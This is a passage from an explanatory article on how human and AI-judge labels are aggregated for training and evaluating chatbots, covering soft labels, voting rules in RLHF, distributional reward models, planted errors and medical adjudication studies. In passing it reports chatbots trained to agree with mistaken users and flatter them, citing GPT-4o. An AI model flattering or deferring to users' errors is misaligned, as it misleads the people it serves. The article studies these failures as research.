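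Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful check in *ALTRA-TEST*, but it has the same limitation. Their method draws three human labels per item, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out a fall in alpha of more than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if human alpha is 0.6, the disagreement is 0.4, so the test must rule out a fall of more than 0.04.

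In the dataset above, human alpha would be 0.52 if both answers were correct equally often. Substituting the judge that is always right would raise it to 0.57, and substituting the one that follows the crowd would raise it to 0.63. Both judges would pass with enough items. Omar and colleagues also suggest ranking judges by the alpha of these mixed panels, which would put the less accurate judge first.

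Omar and colleagues simulated errors that people and judges share. Each item had one tempting wrong label, which attracted half of all mistakes. Judges that made fewer errors than the people passed the test every time if they shared this bias and 91% of the time if they didn't. Judges that made more errors passed only 2% of the time either way. But the simulation left out items that mislead most people, because the simulated people gave the correct label at least half the time on every item. The researchers say the test cannot detect errors a judge shares with human annotators.

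The tests on real data covered 18 models on up to 20 datasets each. With the best prompt for each case, the models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the default prompt they passed in 71, and in 49 of those the judge raised the panel's agreement. Higher agreement could mean that the judge was more accurate than the person it replaced, or that it gave the popular answer more consistently.

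The test worked well on one set of images, for which correct labels were available. It passed eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But people were right 94% of the time on these images, which leaves little room for shared errors. On most of the datasets that recorded preferences between AI outputs, human alpha was below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test at that level, because a pass is then weak evidence that the labels contain a useful signal.

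Recent models can agree closely with people even when nobody knows who is right. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models, 165 crowdworkers and the three researchers themselves classify texts from 14 political-science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and more often than the crowdworkers did. The researchers deliberately treated nobody's labels as the truth, so the study can't show how often they and the models made the same mistake.

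Validation would be even more circular if the human labels came partly from a chatbot. Suppose workers copy half of their answers from the same chatbot, which is as accurate as they are. Their errors then correlate at 0.25, as with the shared search result in the second section, so five workers provide 2.5 effective votes. If they use different chatbots whose errors correlate at 0.39, the correlation between workers falls to about 0.10 and the five provide 3.6 effective votes. A judge based on one of those chatbots would also agree with the "human" labels partly because the chatbot had produced some of them.

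### Using a few human labels to reinterpret a biased panel

A panel of biased judges can still be useful if a developer learns how to interpret its scores. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, use a method called tensor factorisation. It assumes that the quality a rater sees in a model's answer is a sum over a small number of hidden skills:

perceived quality = sum of (model's skill × prompt's need for that skill × weight the rater gives it)

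The method first uses a large number of AI ratings to estimate the models' skills and the prompts' needs. It then holds these fixed and uses a small number of human ratings to estimate the weights that people give to each skill. For example, one AI judge might reward fluency and another a mixture of fluency and accuracy. Together, their scores make it possible to separate the two qualities, and the human ratings show how much people value each. (The skills the method finds don't have to correspond to such recognisable qualities.)

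Maia Polo and colleagues simulated panels of 20 judges who shared a bias, with either 100 or 400 human labels. As long as the judges varied enough, the method recovered human preferences as accurately as with a panel of randomly generated judges. It worked even when the judges' preferences were opposite to people's, because the human labels showed that the scores had to be reversed. The error grew only when the judges were both near-copies of one another and different from people in what they rewarded. With 400 human labels, it was at worst about twice the error with the random panel.

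On BigGen Bench, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, Maia Polo and colleagues used 10% of the human ratings, or about 280, to rank models within particular kinds of task. Their method also predicted human ratings better than methods that used human labels alone. They used judges with different criteria and scoring formats, and their method can reverse a judge's preferences as well as give them less weight. Kohli's attempts at weighting had much less information to use, because each judge contributed only a single vote on the same question.

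The method learns to predict the human labels, so it does not correct them. If people give fluency a weight of 0.7 and accuracy a weight of 0.3, a perfect fit reproduces those weights, including any mistake behind them. Even if some of the AI judges preferred the correct answer about Mercury, the method would adjust their scores to match the people who preferred the Venus essay.

### Do judges learn to prefer familiar text?

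If training on preferences makes a chatbot's writing more predictable, it might also teach the model to favor predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Judges from different companies would then share a bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. The models wrote 1,389 very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured how much a story's predictability affected each judge's choice, holding length constant.

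The trained models wrote more predictable stories than their untrained versions. When scored by a model from the other family, the stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. But when judges were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. Because the test used only ten story prompts, it can't rule out an increase of about 2.7 points for an average pair, or about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

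This is evidence against a large effect in these two families, but the models tested have only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than many commercial judges. The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for the writing of more fully trained models. The experiment followed judges through training but did not trace their preferences to particular human labels, so it can't rule out that judges inherit other human biases.

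Training did strengthen other habits. When the researchers asked which story was more creative, trained judges in both families were more likely to choose the longer one, and the final versions were also more influenced by the order of the stories. Trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, although it chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better".

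## What is gained by keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels?

A majority vote removes the minority's judgement from the training data. If six annotators out of ten call a comment toxic, the label is the same as if all ten had. Developers can instead keep the individual votes, or at least their proportions, and train models on those. The models can then make less confident predictions about items that divide people. The data also reflects the judgement of an annotator who spots an error the others missed, though how much this helps depends on how the model learns from it.

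### How a model learns from a 6–4 split

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, here 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". During training, the model gives a probability q that the comment is toxic, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly q fits the label:

loss = −0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

A hard label records only the majority's answer, so the weights are 1 and 0, and the loss is −ln q.

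| Model's probability of "toxic", q | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

The soft-label loss is lowest when q is 0.6. The hard-label loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

A developer can also enter each annotator's vote separately, which gives the model ten copies of the comment, six marked toxic and four not. Their losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss, so the best q is still 0.6. The two methods differ only when the number of votes varies between items, because items with more votes then count for more. Reward models trained on pooled single comparisons use separate votes in this way. In the earlier example of a chatbot that agreed with mistaken users, training on single votes preserved the 60–40 split,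 and the chatbot agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 92% under majority-of-five labels.

Small panels give poor estimates of these shares. If 60% of the pool would call a comment toxic, three randomly chosen annotators are unanimous 28% of the time. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a third type of label, which gives a range of plausible shares instead of a single one. Such a label could distinguish six votes out of ten from 600 out of 1,000.

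Finer rating scales can reduce the number of annotators needed. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 39 crowdworkers in Thailand, who answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes. The researchers used some workers' answers to predict how the rest's answers were distributed. With a five-point scale, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than a simple average to predict equally well. With yes-or-no answers, it needed almost as many people as the average, so developers who record only which of two chatbot answers won may gain little from such a model.

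### What soft labels improve

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on soft and hard labels from the same votes. They measured accuracy and the KL divergence between each model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares. Lower divergence is better.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Accuracy, hard / soft | KL divergence, hard / soft |
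|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (how polite is a text?) | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |
| Ambiguous images from CIFAR-10H | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |

Soft labels improved accuracy on one dataset and made no clear difference on the other two. The KL divergence fell on all three, by 13%, 16% and 32%. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its figures average about 20%.) Some decrease was likely, because training on soft labels directly reduces this divergence. The lower divergence means that the models reproduced people's votes more closely, including any mistakes in them.

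Collecting more votes can also correct wrong labels, so a gain attributed to soft labels may have come from relabelling. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by comparing soft labels with majority labels from the same new votes. They recruited 480 people, about six per image, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit. Some images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose original labels come from the writing process, not a vote.

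On the MNIST digits that divided the annotators, soft labels raised accuracy against the original labels in three types of network: from 58.0% to 58.9%, from 56.4% to 60.2%, and from 69.8% to 73.7%. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the accuracy gains less important than the models' more appropriate confidence on difficult images. The majority of annotators disagreed with the original label on only about 3% of the MNIST images, so the experiment provides little evidence about items that mislead most people.

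More elaborate methods don't necessarily do better. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, cite a large comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues in which soft labels and separate entries beat more complex approaches. Kang and Mussmann themselves use the votes to decide how much each of a model's errors should count. For an item with two possible labels, the cost of contradicting the majority is the size of

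ln((votes for one label + 1) / (votes for the other + 1))

The penalty for misclassifying an item is 0.34 when ten annotators split 6–4 and 2.40 when all ten agree. On a collection of online comments, one model misclassified 5.3% of items but incurred only 1.8% of the maximum penalty, because most of its errors were on contested comments. Using the same penalties in training gave inconsistent results.

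This way of counting suits matters of opinion, but it fails when annotators share a blind spot. If nine out of ten annotators choose the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one receives a penalty of 1.61, nearly five times the penalty for an error on an item where annotators split 6–4.

### Predicting each annotator

A soft label shows how many people disagreed but not who they were. Models that predict each annotator's label keep that information. A developer can give the model a separate output for each annotator, or include the annotator's identity or background in the input. Such a model might learn, for instance, that one person has a low threshold for calling something offensive.

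Testing these models requires new measures. Plank (2022) complained in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* that most papers on learning from disagreement still scored their models against a single label per item. The Learning with Disagreements competitions offer alternatives. In the 2025 edition, 15 teams predicted either the distribution of votes or each annotator's label on up to four datasets (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

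In one example from the competition, four annotators used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" They gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean, 1.25, hides this disagreement and suggests a weak similarity that none of them reported.

Several teams first predicted each annotator's answer, then combined the predictions into a soft label. One showed a language model ten of an annotator's earlier judgements before asking it to predict the next. Another added demographic details and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most. All of them aimed to predict what people would answer, so a perfect entry would predict four votes for the Venus essay and one for Mercury.

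*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three models trained on HateXplain: one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The dataset contains 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. Of the 950 test posts on which they disagreed, 405 (42.6%) were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

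| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in errors on hate/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Keeping the disagreement did not improve accuracy on posts that annotators disagreed about, but it made the models less confident when they were wrong. A moderation team could use that lower confidence to pick out contested posts for a person to review.

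Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot repair these labels and that developers must change how they collect them. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because accuracy here appears to mean matching the majority. On a post with a 2–1 split, even an annotator picked at random from the original three matches the majority only two thirds of the time. The third model also averaged its 106 outputs to make a prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that this can let the majority outweigh the minority again.

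Jury learning lets the developer choose which annotators' predicted ratings to combine. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a toxicity dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws a jury of matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them, then takes the median of these averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a decision.

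When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would supply by default, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The model that predicted individual jurors' ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels.

The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury changes decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. For toxicity, the choice depends partly on whose standards a community wants to apply. For a factual question, a jury of people who look things up would be ideal, but the developer would first have to know which annotators do so, and the dataset would have to include some of them.

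### Borda counts and the case for majority labels

Developers usually train reward models on pooled comparisons without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained this way ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average share of votes an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

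Suppose the chatbot gives three answers to the question about the closest planet: the Venus essay, a Mercury answer with an explanation, and the single word "Mercury". Sixty per cent of the annotators rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent check the facts and rank the explained Mercury answer first, the single word second and the essay last.

| | Venus essay | Explained Mercury | "Mercury" |
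|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes against the Venus essay | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share against explained Mercury | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share against "Mercury" | 60% | 100% | – |
| Average share (Borda count) | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Comparisons won by majority | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Pooling the votes puts the explained Mercury answer first, although most annotators prefer the essay. If the developer replaces each pair's votes with a majority label, the essay comes first. Keeping the minority's votes leads to the right answer here, but only because fewer than two thirds of annotators prefer the essay. If 80% did, the essay would come first under both methods.

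Pooling can also do harm. Suppose 60% of annotators know that the right answer is Mercury, and the other 40% think it is Venus. The chatbot gives one Mercury answer and two Venus answers, one long and one short, and everyone prefers the long Venus answer to the short one. The long Venus answer then has a Borda count of 70%, against 60% for Mercury, because it wins every comparison with the short one. Majority labels would put Mercury first, because 60% of annotators prefer it to each Venus answer.

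This problem is the basis of a strong argument for majority labels. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers annotators who each rank every answer. It proves that if the developer labels each pair by majority, the reward model ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. An answer that most annotators prefer to each of the others, known as a Condorcet winner, is then certain to come first, which ordinary pooling does not guarantee.

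The two methods coincide when only one annotator judges each pair, which Xiao and colleagues describe as the usual practice because extra votes cost money. They suggest this helps explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults. But the guarantee then applies to the votes the developer collected, and a single careless vote can reverse the label on a pair on which most people would have agreed.

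Majority labels make sense when a product must give one answer and most annotators are likely to be right. They also stop a popular answer from gaining an advantage just because the dataset contains weak alternatives. But the voting guarantees don't ensure that the winning answer is true, so a Condorcet winner can be the Venus essay. In matters of taste, Xiao and colleagues consider it more balanced for a chatbot to give each answer in proportion to the share of annotators who prefer it.

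Neither method records how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% each gain ten, including the information raises the average benefit, but users would vote against it four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only people's choices between answers can always identify the answer with the higher average benefit.

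### Reward models that output a range of scores

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the scores of answer a follow a normal distribution with mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ, and likewise for answer b. Then

probability that a beats b = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the previous section. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the observed choices as likely as possible. An answer that some annotators love and others hate ends up with a large standard deviation.

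Suppose answer a's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while answer b's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Answer a has the higher mean and wins 63% of comparisons. But its first percentile, the score it exceeds 99% of the time, is about −5, compared with −0.2 for b. A cautious developer could use the first percentile as the reward and train the chatbot to prefer b.

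The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset whose annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The reward models had no information about which instruction applied. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched people's choice of the more helpful answer |
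|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from using the low percentile, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used their mean scores. The models also helped detect the mixed instructions. In the version that models scores as a normal distribution, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

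This is good evidence that a reward model can pick up a conflict between two known goals. It is less clear how well the method would detect a small group of annotators who noticed an error. On the Mercury item, using a low percentile would help only if enough informed annotators rejected the Venus essay to widen its range of scores. It would also penalize a correct answer that a misinformed minority rejects.

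### Information, values and mistakes

Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct training target, because the disagreement is information about the item rather than noise around one true label. An experiment in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this argument. Five people judged whether a statement followed from a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split 3–2, so the disagreement didn't come mainly from people who were guessing.

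The same five people then judged each statement against a photograph instead of the text. Disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 items and rose for 85, so richer evidence did not reliably reduce disagreement. Confidence can't establish which reading is right, because people can be confident in a misconception.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank go further and argue that developers should preserve differences between people as an end in itself (the German *Selbstzweck*), even if doing so doesn't improve a model's performance. They cite findings that annotators disagree on more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets and that pure error explains less than a quarter of these cases. Where a system has to give a single decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissenting opinions.

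This argument is strongest when a label records values or tastes. It is weaker for factual questions, such as which planet is closest to Earth, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Publishing a dissenter's explanation would still help with these questions, because a vote for Mercury with the note "I looked it up" is more useful to a reviewer than the vote alone.

Real disagreement, however, mixes legitimate differences with mistakes. Gruber and colleagues warn of a circular argument, in which people take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. One way to tell differences from mistakes is to ask annotators for their reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for VariErr, the two-round dataset from the first section. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. At least a month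 later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if everyone who chose it rejects their own explanation.

In one case, the text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators were asked whether this implied that inserts can cost as much as $5. One said yes, one said the text contradicted it, and two said the text left the question open. The annotators who answered "yes" and "contradicted" later rejected their own explanations. A soft label from the first round would still have given each of their withdrawn answers a quarter of the vote.

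By this definition, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but items still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8. Mistakes and genuine differences were therefore both common, although the researchers had chosen items already known to divide people. The definition also depends on whose judgement counts, since two colleagues accepted the explanation for "contradiction" that its own author had rejected. Chew and colleagues point out that the two rounds also make it possible to estimate an item's difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators.

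Annotators also contradict themselves, which is another reason not to treat every recorded disagreement as a real difference of opinion. In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same annotator rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, a systematic difference that a large panel would not cancel out.

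This explains why removing the most inconsistent annotators could flip the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, as the first section mentioned. If a soft label kept all their votes, some of this inconsistency would look like a group of people who find the prompts acceptable. But the flips don't show that the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. People who are torn may give different answers on different days, and someone who firmly believes that Venus is the closest planet will pass every consistency check. So it makes sense to store every vote, along with repeat judgements and reasons, but not necessarily to weight the votes equally in training.

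### If one rater in ten notices the error

Suppose ten annotators judge the Mercury item and only one looks up the answer. The soft label is 0.9 for the Venus essay and 0.1 for the short, correct answer. A model that fits this label perfectly still predicts that the essay will probably win. A reward model fitted to the same shares scores the essay ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. Further training multiplies the odds of the essay over the short answer by 9 if β is 1, and by about 59,000 if β is 0.2. The dissenting vote remains in the dataset but has practically no effect on the chatbot's answers.

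A reviewer could search the dataset for such votes, but a 9–1 split looks the same whether the dissenter checked the facts or clicked the wrong button. Small panels also often include no dissenter. If one annotator in ten would notice the error, 73% of randomly chosen panels of three contain nobody who does, so their soft labels are identical to the hard ones. If nobody in the pool would notice the error, there is no dissent to keep.

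A developer who wants judgements that the existing annotators can't supply has to recruit different people. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend having members of targeted communities help label hateful posts. They acknowledge that this exposes these annotators to abuse directed at them, and call for fair pay, content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. Xu and colleagues recommend methods from survey research, such as recruiting set numbers of people from each part of the population. They also cite an analysis showing that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whose views are missing.

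These proposals mainly concern values and experience. A demographically varied panel can still share a factual error, such as a misconception about the planets. In that case, the missing annotators may be people with specialist knowledge, or people with the time and instructions to check.

Adding better-informed annotators isn't enough if the developer then pools all the votes. Suppose ten new annotators have to look up the answer, and nine of them choose Mercury. Combined with the original ten, they produce a 10–10 split, and a model trained on it learns only that the question is contested. If the developer records the two groups separately, a reviewer can see that 10% of the original group chose Mercury, compared with 90% of the group that had to look up the answer. The reviewer then knows to check this question, and can use the sources the second group found to judge the answer instead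 of relying on votes.

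## How can a shared error be found and corrected?

Votes alone can't expose an error that most annotators share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point about AI judges that seem to favour long or well-formatted answers. To separate quality from bias in the judges' verdicts, a developer has to make an assumption, add a few trusted labels, or design comparisons in which only the style differs. Evidence of a shared error has to come from something the error did not influence, such as a reference work, a later outcome, or a mistake that the developer planted.

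### Three eye specialists discuss their disagreements

The reasons behind the votes are one source of such evidence. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors grade it from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the worst grade). In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the reference standard. It contained 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Three ophthalmologists who were not retinal specialists graded the same photographs but took no part in the discussion.

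| Share of the 210 cases found | Individuals | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal specialists, before discussion | 74.4% to 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 83.8% |

The specialists' majority vote was better than any one specialist, but it still missed 25 cases that the same three specialists recognised after discussion. It had labelled 22 of those cases as showing no disease. Adding the ophthalmologists' votes didn't help. The majority vote of all six graders missed 32 cases, although some of that increase may come from how the researchers settled ties.

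Many of the errors came from specks of dust on a camera lens, which can look like microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. The same speck appears in many photographs. Some changes didn't correct errors but reflected more precise definitions, which the specialists agreed on as they worked because the standard ones were unclear at the boundaries between grades.

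Most of the 25 missed cases could be ordinary oversights that happened to coincide, rather than evidence of a shared blind spot. If the three specialists had erred independently at their individual rates, their majority would have found about 87% of the cases, close to the actual 88.1%. But the study could not have detected a lesion that all three overlooked, because they discussed only photographs on which they disagreed. Any such error became part of the reference standard.

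The choice of labels also affected what the researchers could learn about their algorithm. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. When they gave the algorithm sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose by less than 0.01 when measured against the specialists' majority vote. Measured against the consensus, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel in the coarser images and about seven in the sharper ones. The majority had labelled 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy, so an algorithm that began to detect such small signs would often have been marked wrong. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC clearly improved against both sets of labels.

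Discussion takes a lot of time, but a developer doesn't need it for every item. Krause and colleagues trained their model on 1.67 million photographs with ordinary labels. They used consensus grades for another 3,737 photographs to choose the image resolution and other settings.

Discussion can also spread an error. If the four annotators who preferred the Venus essay had argued with the one who checked, they might have pressured that person into agreeing, and the record would then show five votes for Venus. In the eye study, discussion raised 97 of the 113 grades it changed. The specialists probably found signs they had overlooked, but grades would also rise if discussion had only made the group more cautious. Keeping the original votes at least lets a reviewer see what the discussion changed.

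A second panel can test whether the result depends on who was on the first. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared the grades that five panels of three specialists each settled on for 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four used an online tool. The online panels' grades agreed with the in-person panel's with a weighted kappa of 0.92 to 0.96, so one persuasive member is unlikely to have decided many grades. But specialists with similar training could still all be wrong about the same photographs.

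Comparing a photograph with others can settle some of these cases. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) found that two of three senior specialists had marked lens dust as microaneurysms. The dust was recognizable because it appeared at the same coordinates in photographs of different patients. By looking for these repeated coordinates, rather than taking a vote, the researchers found 1,767 possible false microaneurysms in 638 photographs.

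### Knee pain that radiologists' grades missed

Discussion helps less when every grader correctly applies the same incomplete definition. Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis on a decades-old scale developed in white British populations. In a large US dataset, Black patients reported much more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays had the same grade. Either the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale missed something inside it. Adding more radiologists who used the same scale could not have shown which explanation was right.

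Researchers in the United States answered part of this question by changing the label. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

| | Difference in pain between Black and other patients | Share of the difference explained |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.6 points | – |
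| Adjusted for radiologists' grades | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Adjusted for the network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognise patients' race. A network trained without any Black patients explained only about half as much of the difference as networks trained on diverse datasets of the same size.

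Reported pain is also an imperfect standard. It varies for many reasons that an X-ray can't show, and the network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The researchers couldn't identify which features of the knee the network was using. They also had no evidence on whether patients with a high score and a low grade would benefit from surgery.

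For AI answers, a comparable outcome might be whether a program passes its tests, a forecast comes true or a repair works. These outcomes often arrive late, and things other than the answer can affect them. The outcome also must not depend on the suspected bias. Repeat visits to a chatbot can't reveal flattery if flattery brings people back, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests.

### Planting errors

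Developers can create their own evidence by adding items with known answers. These are usually attention checks, like the nonsensical answers in the third section. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that annotators can easily spot such checks, pass them and still do poor work on the real task.

Even people who pay attention throughout can share a bias. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents trained chatbots and visitors compared the chatbots' answers. Visitors passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic. In the ordinary comparisons, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. This doesn't prove a bias, since longer answers may often have been better, but the nearly perfect score on the checks isn't evidence against one.

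To find a blind spot, a developer has to plant the kind of error that annotators might share. For example, the developer could write 100 long, confident answers, change one important fact in each, and pair each with a short, correct answer. If the majority prefers the false answer in 70 pairs, the estimated failure rate is 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of different planted errors, because showing one planted error to a thousand annotators would measure only how misleading that item is.

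*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) requires test questions to have sufficiently certain answers and to look like the other items, since annotators might otherwise try only on the test questions. Reusing a small pool is risky because workers come to recognise the questions and flag them, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). The same paper cites a rule of thumb for estimation tasks, such as guessing prices, that the number of test questions per worker should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would answer 20 test questions. If they get 80% right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, which is enough to identify a very careless worker but not to rank good ones.

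The same approach works for AI judges. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from pairs of answers with a known human preference and added one of 12 irrelevant cues, such as a citation, emotional language or a note that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. They counted only pairs that a judge had got right before the change, which separates errors caused by the cue from errors the judge would have made anyway. However, the human preferences came from HelpSteer3-Preference, whose filtering rule would have discarded the only correct vote on the Mercury item. If a label was wrong, the study would have excluded that pair for any judge that initially chose the better answer.

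Planting good errors takes skill and time, and it reveals only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. The failure rate also can't be applied directly to the rest of the dataset, since planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

### Answers that differ only in style

To test for a suspected style bias, the developer can hold the content fixed and vary the style, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for padding, lists and other features. But one such comparison can leave the cause unclear, because a judge that prefers a padded answer may favor length itself or may have mistaken the padding for extra information.

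*Judging the Judges* tested five AI judges on pairs in which the longer answer was padded, and on pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, so that the longer one was more complete. On the truncated pairs, all five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. On the padded pairs, three judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude leaned towards the concise one. A developer who looked only at the truncated pairs would have thought all five judges were equally sound.

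These pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on additional pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature was labelled worse. The average difference between how often the models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models' performance on a general reward-model test stayed about the same. The models still contradicted the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%.

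The standard here was the majority judgment of three people. The training can therefore remove a bias that models have and people don't, such as a bias toward padding, but if people are wrong to prefer lists, the corrected models will be wrong too. The training also requires the developer to decide in advance which feature is undesirable, as does the penalty for agreeing with mistaken users. Rewriting an answer can also change more than the intended feature, because a change of tone can alter what the answer claims.

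### Adjusting scores for length and style

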